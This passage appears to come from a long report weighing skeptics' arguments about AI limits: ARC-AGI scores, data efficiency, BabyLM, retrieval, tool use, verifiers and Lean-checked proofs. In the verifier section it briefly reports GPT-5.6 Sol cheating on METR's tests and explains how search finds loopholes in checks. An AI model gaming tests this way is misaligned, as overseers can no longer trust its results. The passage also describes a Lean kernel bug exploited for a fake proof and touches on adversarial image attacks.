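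The reasoning models are still neural networks trained on data, so this is not evidence of a ceiling on deep learning. Scale also remained useful after the change of method, since o3 did better with more computing power. This evidence supports a skeptic who said in 2019 that the field needed new ideas, but not one who said that it needed to replace deep learning.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result "*extraordinarily* vindicating". He had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and the notes Astra kept resemble one. Astra wrote them in its own compact code, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. When ARC Prize let it run code, Astra also wrote small programs for particular games, including one that predicted how patrolling guards would move.

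This supports Marcus's view that symbols are useful for such problems. It gives less support to the view that engineers must build a symbolic system into the machine, since Astra produced its notation during play and scored 62.7% without any code to run. Marcus also cautioned that nobody knew how robust the ability was, and complained that OpenAI had disclosed little about how Astra works. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's improvement over Sol came from scale, new training methods, or practice on similar games. Chollet had predicted that companies would train for ARC-AGI-3 as well, though at greater expense.

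### The charge of moving the test

Each time models did well on ARC, its makers produced a harder version, and critics can reasonably ask whether any result would have satisfied the makers. Chollet had answered the same complaint about chess by arguing that skill at a task shows intelligence only if the task consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of problems. That reply does not work for ARC, because ARC was his attempt to create such a task.

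Chollet's better defense is what he wrote before the scores rose. His 2019 paper lists ARC's weaknesses, including that it might be open to shortcuts and that nobody had shown that success on it predicted success elsewhere. The paper also suggests an interactive test to measure how much feedback a solver needs, which is roughly what ARC-AGI-3 became. Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in 2022. In the December 2024 report on o3, Chollet predicted that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 and announced that a third version with a completely different format was coming.

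The newer versions seem to measure something that the older ones missed. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A different harness might raise the last figure, but doing well on the grids of the first two versions clearly did not guarantee doing well on the games of the third. The limitation has *moved* for models like this one, but it is close to *removed* on all three versions for the leading models. GPT-6.2 has scored 100% on the games, and models from Google and Anthropic have scored over 97%.

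Each new version has also lasted less time than the one before. Leading models took about five years to reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1, about 15 months at most on ARC-AGI-2, and about six months on ARC-AGI-3, partly because companies paid more attention to the later versions. Even so, this record gives skeptics little reason to expect the next test to last for years. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after Astra's release, Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted. He also brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

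ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove it. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and their moves always have the same effects, unlike much of what people deal with at work. In 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. For its next test, the foundation is considering open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself, neither of which is easy for ordinary people. A test of innovation could show that AI still falls short of the best human researchers, but it would not be the kind of task Chollet described.

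## Do models still need far more data than people?

Models still need far more data than people to learn a language, roughly 10,000 times as much by common estimates. The skeptics' complaint about data therefore still holds for training, but once trained, a leading model can often pick up a new task from a few examples.

### Learning in training and learning in context

Sample efficiency has two meanings for a language model. The first is how much data the model needs in training. Training changes the network's connections in many small steps, so a model usually needs many examples of a pattern to learn it. The second is how quickly the trained model learns from its context, the text it is given. If a user types in the rules of an unfamiliar card game and two sample hands, the model may play a third hand correctly. Its connections don't change, so it loses the rules when the conversation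 ends unless software saves them.

A model that needs a vast amount of training data can still learn a task from little data once trained. GPT-4, which was trained on an enormous amount of text, became much better at base-nine addition after 16 worked examples. GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the human reference to complete a level of ARC-AGI-3. The worked examples may have partly drawn out a skill GPT-4 already had, but this is a less likely explanation for Astra's success because the games it played were private.

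Models also seem to need a lot of training before they can learn quickly from context. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more probable. These form only after a model has trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times as many words as a person hears by age 13.

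### A child's words and a model's tokens

Estimates of how much language children hear vary widely. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses 13,000 words a day, and *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) assumes 30,000. At these rates, a child would hear about 62 million or 142 million words by age 13. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts the total by that age at about 100 million, with a range of 50 to 200 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites 350 million by college age.

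DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, according to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023). At 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 1.08 trillion words, or 10,800 times the roughly 100 million words a child hears by age 13. If the child hears as few as 50 million words or as many as 200 million, the ratio is 21,500 or 5,400, respectively.

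Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, similarly put the data gap between models and people at three or four orders of magnitude. Developers of the leading models rarely publish their token counts, but Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, notes that even open models routinely train on trillions of words, so the gap is probably no smaller now.

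### What the word count leaves out

Chinchilla's training text covered far more subjects than any child learns. Suppose, very generously, that the model learned 1,000 subjects from it, each of which would take a person another 100 million words to learn. The ratio of the model's words to the person's would then fall from about 10,800 to 11. Nobody knows the right number of subjects, so comparing people and models on the same abilities is more informative.

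Children also learn from more than words. A child who hears "cup" can often see one, reach for it and get a reaction. *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* cites critics who point out that models learn from fixed collections of text, without a body, social contact or immediate feedback.

Adding pictures or a teacher has so far not helped much in BabyLM, an annual contest to train language models on 100 million words or fewer. It should help if sight and teaching explain why children need less data than models. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry trained on pictures and text beat the organizers' own models, and no entry taught by a larger model beat the text-only entries. This is weak evidence, because few teams tried and the supplied picture data may have held them back. But children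 born blind also learn to talk, so sight can't be the whole explanation.

Evolution may have done some of people's learning in advance. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saw a strong case that evolution gave people a head start in vision, hearing and movement, which might explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Sutskever concluded that people may have a better way of learning than models do.

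Engineers have more reason for hope if evolution gave people a better learning method than if it gave them a great deal of specific knowledge. Someone might discover the method, whereas models would have to get the knowledge from data. The question is unsettled for language, since linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky hold that children are born with constraints on which grammars they consider.

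Frank found a more specific difference between children and models. In his analysis, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to t^κ, where t is the child's age. If every hour of listening counted equally, κ would be 1, but the estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 in data on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. If a child has an even chance of saying a word at 20 months, the chance at 22 months is 52% with a κ of 1 and 73% with a κ of 10.6.

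Small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children had a κ of about 1 on a comparable measure. Children therefore learn more from each new sentence as they grow, unlike these models. Frank suggests this is because children's memory and processing speed improve, and because they use the language they already know to work out the rest. The data come from parents' reports and can't establish the cause.

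### What models learn from 100 million words

BabyLM holds the amount of language nearly fixed. Teams train on either 100 million or 10 million words, and since 2025 they have been limited to about ten passes through the text.

The entries do best on grammar. A test called BLiMP presents pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best English score in May 2026 was 80.75%, from a model trained on about 100 million words. *Reading Without a Reader* reports 80.5% for Pythia-410M, an ordinary small model trained on about 230 billion words. If both teams scored the test the same way, the contest entry did as well with about 1/2,300 of the text. So most of the text in ordinary training seems unnecessary for this kind of grammar.

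Other abilities are much weaker. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading entries on the 10-million-word leaderboard as of September 8, 2026. The chance level for tracking objects assumes five possible answers, as in the 2025 contest.

| Test | Scores | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | 67–73% | 50% |
| Tracking objects as they are moved around | 17–29% | 20% |
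| Judging everyday physical actions | 36–41% | 37.5% |

Qiushi Engine, an AI research system, developed the top entry. Its overall score of 42.25, an average of nine quite different measures, was less than half a point above the best from another team. In the 2025 contest, no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winning method. Ordering the text from simple to complex, as one might for a child, has been the most popular idea but has not reliably helped. Charpentier and colleagues found that changing the network's design or what it has to predict worked better.

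Even these results overstate how efficiently the models learn. A model that makes ten passes through 100 million words reads a billion words, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organizers originally defended repetition by arguing that people can learn from their memories. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, object that nobody has justified this comparison. They also note that much of the text is written language, and that models trained on realistic amounts still generally do worse than people on tests of syntax. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* adds that early entries could not produce or understand basic questions, which children can do by age two.

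### Trading computing power for data

Developers can also get more from the same text by using more computing power. But the obvious methods, repeating the text or enlarging the network, soon lead to overfitting, in which the network keeps fitting its training text more closely but gets worse at predicting new text.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested two remedies on 200 million tokens of web text. One was to strengthen weight decay, which pulls a network's connections toward zero and so discourages it from memorizing. Their largest networks did best with about 30 times the usual weight decay. The other was to train several networks separately and average their predictions, which helps because each network learns somewhat different patterns.

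Together, these methods would match the standard recipe with 5.17 times less data. That figure is an extrapolation to an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size, but much of the gain is available in practice. A single small network trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. When the researchers trained an existing model further on mathematics, 4 billion tokens with these methods worked better than 73 billion without them.

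Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further with 100 million tokens. They saved a copy of each network after every two passes through the text, trained later copies partly on the predictions of earlier ones, and combined the copies' predictions, giving more weight to the most useful. After 960 passes in total, the combination predicted new text as well as a simpler recipe would with 12.9 times as much data. On three sets of science and common-sense questions, the average gain was 16-fold. Kim and colleagues used a stronger recipe for comparison, so the two studies' gains are not directly comparable.

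Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, passed text through the same network layer repeatedly, which adds computation without adding many connections that could overfit. With about 10 million words of training data, this network averaged 46.2 on three tests, compared with 45.1 for the best ordinary network.

These methods reduce the limitation in small experiments. At full scale, a 13-fold saving would cut the ratio from 10,800 to about 830, which is still a large gap. The methods also don't learn as children do, since making 960 passes through 100 million tokens takes as much processing as reading 96 billion tokens once.

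### Has data been the limit?

Sutskever told Patel that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a model to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and said that a second student who does nearly as well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. He also said that training text is finite and that the field was returning from an "age of scaling" to an "age of research". He did not predict a stall, because he thought people's abilities prove that a better method exists.

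One reply is that inefficiency matters little until data runs out. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains that computing power is the constraint when text is plentiful. Progress since Sutskever's remarks supports this reply, because agents now complete much longer tasks and AI has solved open mathematical problems. But many of those gains came in fields where software can check answers, which lets developers use computing power to produce new training examples. These gains are weaker evidence about fields where software cannot check answers.

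A shortage of text could still limit training. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power spent on this stage of training grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by only 3%. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the size of the network times the number of tokens, so a developer who increases both equally needs twice as much text each year as the year before. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* cites a finding that up to four passes through the same text are nearly as good as new text. Four passes would cover about two years of that growth, and a fivefold saving would cover about two more, if both results hold at the largest scale.

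### When inefficiency would slow progress

Inefficient learning matters most where nobody can collect more data. If a hospital has 40 records of a rare disease, more computing power won't add to them. A model can apply knowledge from other subjects to those records, as a doctor does, but it has to learn whatever is peculiar to the disease from the records themselves.

How long each attempt takes also matters. Sutskever noted that in reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a score, and that it learns relatively little from each attempt. If a skill takes 10,000 attempts to learn, 100 computers running one-minute attempts can finish in under two hours, but 100 laboratories running week-long experiments need almost two years.

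Many jobs also require knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which customers need a phone call or why a team abandoned an earlier design. Patel estimated that new employees at Sutskever's company probably become productive within six months. An AI agent can keep notes and read them back into its context, which works if it notices what is worth recording. Training it further on the job's data would make the lessons permanent, but one workplace may produce too little data. Yang and colleagues point out that training on a new skill can also damage existing ones.

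Developers can copy a trained model, which partly makes up for its slow learning. If a model needs 100 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, and 1,000 copies then do that job, the experience needed per copy is a tenth of what a person needs. Copying helps with work that is much the same everywhere, but not with a job that exists at only one company.

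## How do retrieval, tools and checking work around these limitations?

Retrieval, tools and checking let a system answer correctly more often than its language model could alone, but they mostly leave the model's own weaknesses in place. Software can fetch documents for the model to read, run exact calculations for it, or test many of its answers and keep one that passes. Testing answers has worked best in mathematics, where a program can check every step of a proof.

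### Retrieving documents before answering

A model that has learned almost nothing about a small-town dentist may make up a birthday for him. Retrieval-augmented generation supplies the missing fact at the moment someone asks for it:

1. Beforehand, software divides a collection of documents into passages and converts each one into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
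2. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and finds the passages with the closest numbers.
3. It puts those passages into the model's context, with an instruction to answer from them and cite them.
4. The model writes its answer one token at a time, as usual.

An agent with web search can also write its own queries, read the results and search again.

Retrieval fills gaps in what the model knows, including events after its training. It doesn't stop the model from misreading a passage or from guessing when the search finds nothing useful. Suppose the search finds the right passage for 180 of 200 questions, and the model reads 95% of those passages correctly. It then answers 171 questions correctly and nine incorrectly. If it guesses on the other 20 instead of abstaining, and every guess is wrong, the number of false answers rises from nine to 29.

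Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested retrieval for legal research in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They put over 200 legal questions to GPT-4 without retrieval and to research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which use retrieval. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, and the products on 17% to 33%. Retrieval seems to have helped a lot, though the products may have differed from GPT-4 in other ways.

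One of the LexisNexis errors involved a real source. When asked about abortion restrictions, the product applied a legal test that the Supreme Court had discarded in 2022. Older decisions closely match such a question because they discuss that test at length, but nothing in their text shows that a later court overruled them.

The Stanford rates describe products from 2024. Newer models seem to make better use of search results, since Gemini 3 Pro's errors fell more with search than without it. But Claude Opus 4.5 still often hallucinated in Dongyang Fan and colleagues' tests of long conversations, even with web search.

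### Handing exact work to a program

If someone asks a model to multiply 48,317 by 9,062, it can write a line of code instead of predicting the digits. The harness runs the code, puts the result (437,848,654) into the model's context, and lets the model continue. The program gives the same correct result every time.

Having a computer do the arithmetic removes slips in calculation. Phi-2's trouble with altered school problems disappeared when this was done. It also helps with long, repetitive work. A program can add 10,000 numbers without becoming less accurate toward the end, whereas models that kept a running total made more mistakes as they went on.

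A model that uses code still has to choose what to calculate. In the problem about Oliver's kiwis, a program that subtracts the five small ones returns 185, but the right answer is 190. The program can't correct invented inputs either. If the model makes up a company's revenue for two years, the code will correctly calculate a growth rate from those made-up figures.

Delegating can also save energy. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes an experiment by Timothy Duggan and colleagues in which a system that combined a neural network with symbolic planning used nearly 100 times less energy than a purely neural one. He acknowledges that the system was built for one purpose, so the saving may not carry over to a general assistant.

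### Generating many candidates and checking them

A model often gives different answers to the same question, so a system can ask it repeatedly and use a verifier (a program, a model or a person) to pick out a correct answer. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p and the verifier never errs, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, 20 independent attempts have a 98.8% chance (1 − 0.8^20) of including at least one correct answer, so a system that can reliably check answers will nearly always find one.

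A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers changes this considerably. If it accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, the probability that an accepted answer is right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If 20% of a model's attempts are correct, and a verifier accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones, then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.04), or 83%, of the attempts it accepts are correct. Further attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't raise this percentage.

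Harder problems need a much better verifier, because more of the candidates are wrong. The table shows how often an accepted answer is right.

| Success rate per attempt | Verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers | Accepts 1% | Accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

If only 1% of generated answers are correct, the verifier can accept only about one in every 10,000 wrong answers if 99% of the answers it accepts are to be correct. A person skimming the output probably couldn't manage that, and neither could another language model with a typical error rate.

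The formulas also assume that attempts are independent. A model might instead solve the same fifth of the problems every time and never solve the rest. Its average success rate would still be 20%, but 20 attempts would solve no more problems than one. Real models fall somewhere in between, as GPT-5 did on METR's two-hour tasks.

Verifiers can also make the same mistakes as each other. If two verifiers each accept 5% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, both would accept only 0.25% of wrong answers, which raises the chance that an accepted answer is correct from 83% to 99%. If the second verifier is a copy that makes the same mistakes as the first, that chance stays at 83%.

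When no verifier exists, a system can sample the model many times and take the most common answer. This works if the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and each wrong answer less often. But if one wrong answer comes up 30% of the time, a system that takes enough samples will almost always choose it.

### A computer-checked proof

Mathematicians can check proofs almost perfectly with Lean, a programming language for writing them. Its core, the kernel, tests each step against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. A model can therefore try any number of wrong steps and waste only computing power.

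Formal proofs used to take too long for most research. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, which Lee (2026) discusses in *(auto)formalization, but why*, took a team of more than a dozen people from December 2020 to July 2022 to validate one proof for the mathematician Peter Scholze. AI has since taken over most of the writing. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, reports that he and his collaborators formalized a major theorem about fluid flow in roughly 48 hours, producing 414,000 lines of code. The two theorems are very different, but Armstrong, who works on this kind of mathematics, thought formalization had gone from possible to easy within six months.

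Proof checkers also let people divide a problem into small parts, solve them separately and combine the results, as Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) explains. This addresses compounding errors. Suppose a proof has 100 parts and a model gets each one right 20% of the time. It has essentially no chance of getting all 100 right at the first attempt. If a checker tests each part and the model retries until it passes, the proof takes about 500 attempts on average, counting every try at every part.

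The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is a good example of what checking can do. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem in which n on-off switches must satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes up to 2^n attempts. According to the hypothesis, any algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm with a running time of

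2^O(n log log n / √log n)

Divided by n, this exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, so eventually it falls below cn for any constant c.

Anthropic's model used 14 million output tokens to find its algorithm, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). By LeCun's argument, a run that long would almost certainly fail, because even a one-in-a-million chance of an unrecoverable error per token would leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of avoiding one throughout the run. The model evidently could abandon bad ideas, and the proof checker then guarded against any that remained in the proof.

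Only a proof could show that the new part of OpenAI's algorithm works, because that part never runs on a problem anyone could test. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every setting of the variables unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

Human reviewers are a less dependable check on long proofs than Lean. Novaknown reports that László Babai's algorithm for comparing networks stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in its analysis. Lean's kernel would not have accepted a proof with that error. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the correctness of OpenAI's earlier proof about the equations of fluid flow.

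A correct proof may still be hard to learn from. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" that specialists need to turn into understanding. The first version of its refutation of ETH was reportedly unreadable, and a team spent ten days rewriting it. A month after the announcement, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler argument.

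### Where the remedies stop working

Lean checks whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not whether the theorem is the one its author meant to prove. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor therefore recommend in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that mathematicians learn to read formal statements even if a model writes all the proofs. To practice, they had a model translate the same theorem twice, once with a subtle error, and tried to find the faulty version.

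A formal statement can differ from the paper even when the result is correct. OpenAI's formal theorem gives a slightly slower running time than its paper does, but it still refutes the hypothesis, and Szeider confirmed that the formal statement expresses what OpenAI intended. Anthropic had AI models compare its formal proof with the printed one. No mechanical check shows that the formal statement matches the paper, so the company kept the file containing the statement short enough for a reader to check. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, has since read both companies' statements but did not compare them with the papers.

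A label such as "machine-verified" guarantees little on its own, because the proof checker Lean accepts statements called axioms without proof. Reservoir, a directory of Lean software, has an entry called *p_ne_np* that is described as a verified proof that P does not equal NP, although that problem is still open. The description mentions two axioms. If either one assumes the hard part, every step can pass the checker without the problem being solved.

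The checker may have a flaw. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a bug that let a malicious program make Lean's kernel accept any theorem, including a false one. Three days before the fix, Ramana Kumar published a fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it used the bug. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they had a repair ready an hour after they received a report. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have the same bug. But someone could write a proof that exploited a different bug in each checker, so using two checkers protects better against accidents than against deliberate attacks.

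A system that searches for answers that pass a check may also find flaws in the check, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cheated on METR's tests. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 solves a problem honestly, while one in 1,000 exploits a loophole in the tests. About ten in eleven accepted answers will then exploit the loophole. Making more attempts only finds these answers sooner, so the developers have to close the loophole.

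Much of the work people want done, including work like METR's judgment tasks, has no quick and easy check. A person can check it, but this can take a long time. If a lawyer needs 30 minutes to check a draft and one draft in five is acceptable, each usable draft takes two and a half hours of checking on average, and the lawyer might have written it faster.

Retrieval similarly depends on its sources. A mathematician quoted by skybrian had models summarize a theory from classic papers for use in a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. When the company Logos tried to formalize the summary, it found an explicit counterexample to one of the claims. A system that had retrieved the summary to answer a question would have repeated the error with a citation. Formalization caught the error because the claim was mathematical, but no such procedure exists for catching a wrong date in a news article.

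### Who deserves the credit?

Marcus has long advocated neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic systems. His essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* argues that networks are good at learning but weak at generalization, while symbolic systems are the opposite, so each can make up for the other's weakness. If that is right, the success of retrieval, tools and proof checkers supports the skeptics' view.

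Marcus's *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is better "because it is neurosymbolic" and not because of scaling. Leaked source code showed that one of its central components is 3,167 lines of conventional code, with 486 points where fixed rules determine what happens next. In a post from May, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code in the product. Two weeks later, Marcus (2026) called the wider use of such tools "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years.

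Critics accuse Marcus of retreating from a bold claim, that language models are the wrong approach, to a much weaker one, that they should be able to run code. They add that companies have connected models to code interpreters for years and that hardly anyone thought a network should do all its own arithmetic. The charge is partly unfair, since Marcus had already proposed in 2018 to keep deep learning as one tool among many. But his definition of neuro-symbolic AI is now so broad that it is hard to think of a commercial AI product that wouldn't qualify. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) call the field a "broad church".

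One can test how much symbolic code contributes to a system by changing either the code or the model while keeping the other the same. Counting lines of code doesn't show this. Web browsers and payroll programs also contain thousands of fixed rules, and nobody would expect either to write software if connected to a language model from 2020. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol with the same simple harness, so most of that gain must have come from the model. Another harness raised Astra's score further, but mainly by preserving the model's own reasoning, which is far from what Marcus means by symbolic AI. Marcus's essay offers no such comparison for Claude Code. One could make it by running an old model in the current harness and the current model in an old one.

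Models now also do some of the work of building the symbolic parts. Astra wrote its own small programs for the games, and models write most of the Lean code in projects like Armstrong's. This fits the view of critics who think the network does the important work. It also fits Marcus's view that networks need symbols, because writing programs would be pointless if the models could do as well without them.

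In the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the network found the algorithm, which Lean could not have done, and Lean checked the proof. Without that check, mathematicians would have had much less reason to trust a proof taken from millions of tokens of model output. The two roles are harder to separate in training, where developers use programs to score a model's attempts at mathematics and code. A model trained this way may later solve a problem without any tools, but it acquired some of that skill from a symbolic checker. Marcus can fairly claim that symbolic programs turned out to matter. His further claim, that they and not scaling explain the recent gains, would need evidence from experiments that change one part at a time.

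## Do people make the same errors, and what follows if they do?

People make most of the kinds of errors described so far. Scientists misquote papers, witnesses remember things that never happened, and students solve a logic puzzle in one setting but fail it in another. So a weakness that people share can't by itself keep a model from performing at a human level. But a person and a model can fail equally often for different reasons, and one kind of failure may do more harm than the other.

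### What a shared weakness can prove

Lawyers sometimes state falsehoods as facts and still do their jobs, so the same error doesn't by itself show that a model couldn't do a lawyer's job. A critic would need a more specific claim, such as that models make the error too often or don't notice it afterwards.

The argument that people make the same errors doesn't show that a model can do the job. A lawyer with a poor memory may still know which cases to look up, while a model with the same error rate may not. The argument is also irrelevant to work for which people aren't reliable enough, such as adding up a bank's accounts, which they handed over to computers long ago.

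In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that research comparing people and machines had neglected the distinction between competence and performance. Competence is the knowledge or ability a system has, and performance is what it does under particular conditions. Someone who mumbles after dental surgery speaks badly but still knows the language. To make comparisons fairer, Firestone proposed giving the machine people's limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task so that it demands the same thing of both.

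A practical way to tell whether a failure reflects performance or a lack of competence is to remove the suspected obstacle and try again. Without such a test, any failure could be excused as mere performance. GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 62.7% to over 98% when its harness preserved its reasoning, so the lower score mostly reflected the test conditions. KataGo still lost to new loop attacks after far more search and special training, which suggests that it lacked the competence.

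### Misquotation and false memory

*Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine* (Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies of medical journals. Reviewers in these studies checked whether the sources an article cited supported its statements. Of about 32,000 citations checked, around 17% were wrong, and about half of those errors were serious.

A model makes the same error when it cites a real document that doesn't support its claim. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had a hallucination rate of about 30% in long conversations. That test used deliberately hard questions, while the medical authors had chosen their own subjects and had months to check, so the two rates can't be used to judge who is more accurate. Published science still functions despite many bad citations, perhaps because few readers rely on any one of them.

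People also produce false memories in the laboratory. In *Creating False Memories* (1995), Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read students lists of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", which all suggest "sleep", which was not on the list. In their second experiment, with 15 words per list, students wrote down the missing word 55% of the time. On a later recognition test, students who had first tried to recall the lists accepted the missing words 81% of the time, about as often as words they had heard.

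Both people and models fill in a missing record with something plausible. But the students made their error because 15 related words all suggested the same answer, while a model asked for an obscure dentist's birthday gets it wrong because almost nothing in its training data points to any particular date. The causes differ, so a remedy for one error might not help with the other.

### The same logic in a different setting

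Changing the setting of a problem can affect people more than it affects recent models. In the psychologist Peter Wason's puzzle, four cards show A, B, 2 and 3. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver must pick the cards that could break the rule "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The right choice is A and 2, but most people pick A and 3, or A alone.

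In *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task* (1982), Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida a version of the task about drinking. The cards represented people in a bar, and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Nearly three-quarters of the students correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. None of them solved the abstract version, which has the same logic.

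By comparison, OpenAI's o3 lost about 13 percentage points when researchers changed the setting of Putnam problems. If a drop like that showed that a solver doesn't reason at all, it would show the same of the students. The students' success is harder to interpret, because some psychologists think people have a special skill for spotting cheaters. If so, the drinking version measures that skill rather than general competence in logic.

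Wording can also change people's choices when the facts stay the same. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), asked students to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that the first program would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. Only 22% of another group chose the same program when it was described as one under which 400 people would die.

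### Altered pictures and hurried viewers

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues tested whether pictures altered to fool networks also mislead people. They limited both the networks and the people, much as Firestone later recommended. They gave ten networks an extra layer that blurred pictures roughly as the eye does, then computed changes that fooled all ten at once. They showed 38 people each picture for roughly 65 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and asked them to choose quickly between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The changes could be as large as 32 of the 255 brightness steps, four times the usual limit in tests on CIFAR-10.

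People made more mistakes on pictures altered with an added pattern than on the originals. They also made more mistakes than when the researchers added the same pattern upside down, so the pattern did more than make the picture harder to see. When a picture showed neither of the two options, people chose the one the pattern was meant to suggest more than half the time.

The effect occurs even when people aren't rushed. In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (2023), Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues let people look at two altered pictures for as long as they liked and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the picture altered toward the named category slightly more often, even when no pixel had changed by more than two steps.

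People and networks therefore seem to share some sensitivity to these patterns, but the effect is much larger in networks. People with time to look can still tell that the picture shows a dog, whereas a strong attack reduces an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to zero. The shared sensitivity is a reason to doubt that such patterns are meaningless noise, but the networks' errors are still a limitation.

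### Equal error rates, different errors

Two systems that are each right 80% of the time may fail on the same pictures or on completely different ones. Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann measured this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). If the two are right with probabilities p and q, and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

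of the pictures. If the observed share is o, their error consistency is

κ = (o − e)/(1 − e)

If p and q are both 80%, e is 68%. If the two systems are both right or both wrong on 84% of pictures, κ is 0.5. It would be 1 if they always failed on the same pictures and 0 if they agreed no more often than expected by chance.

Geirhos and his co-authors found that κ between people and image networks was only a little above zero, while different networks were very consistent with each other. Those networks are old, and later ones trained on much more data are closer to people. But the result shows why getting the same score as people is weak evidence that a network uses the same method.

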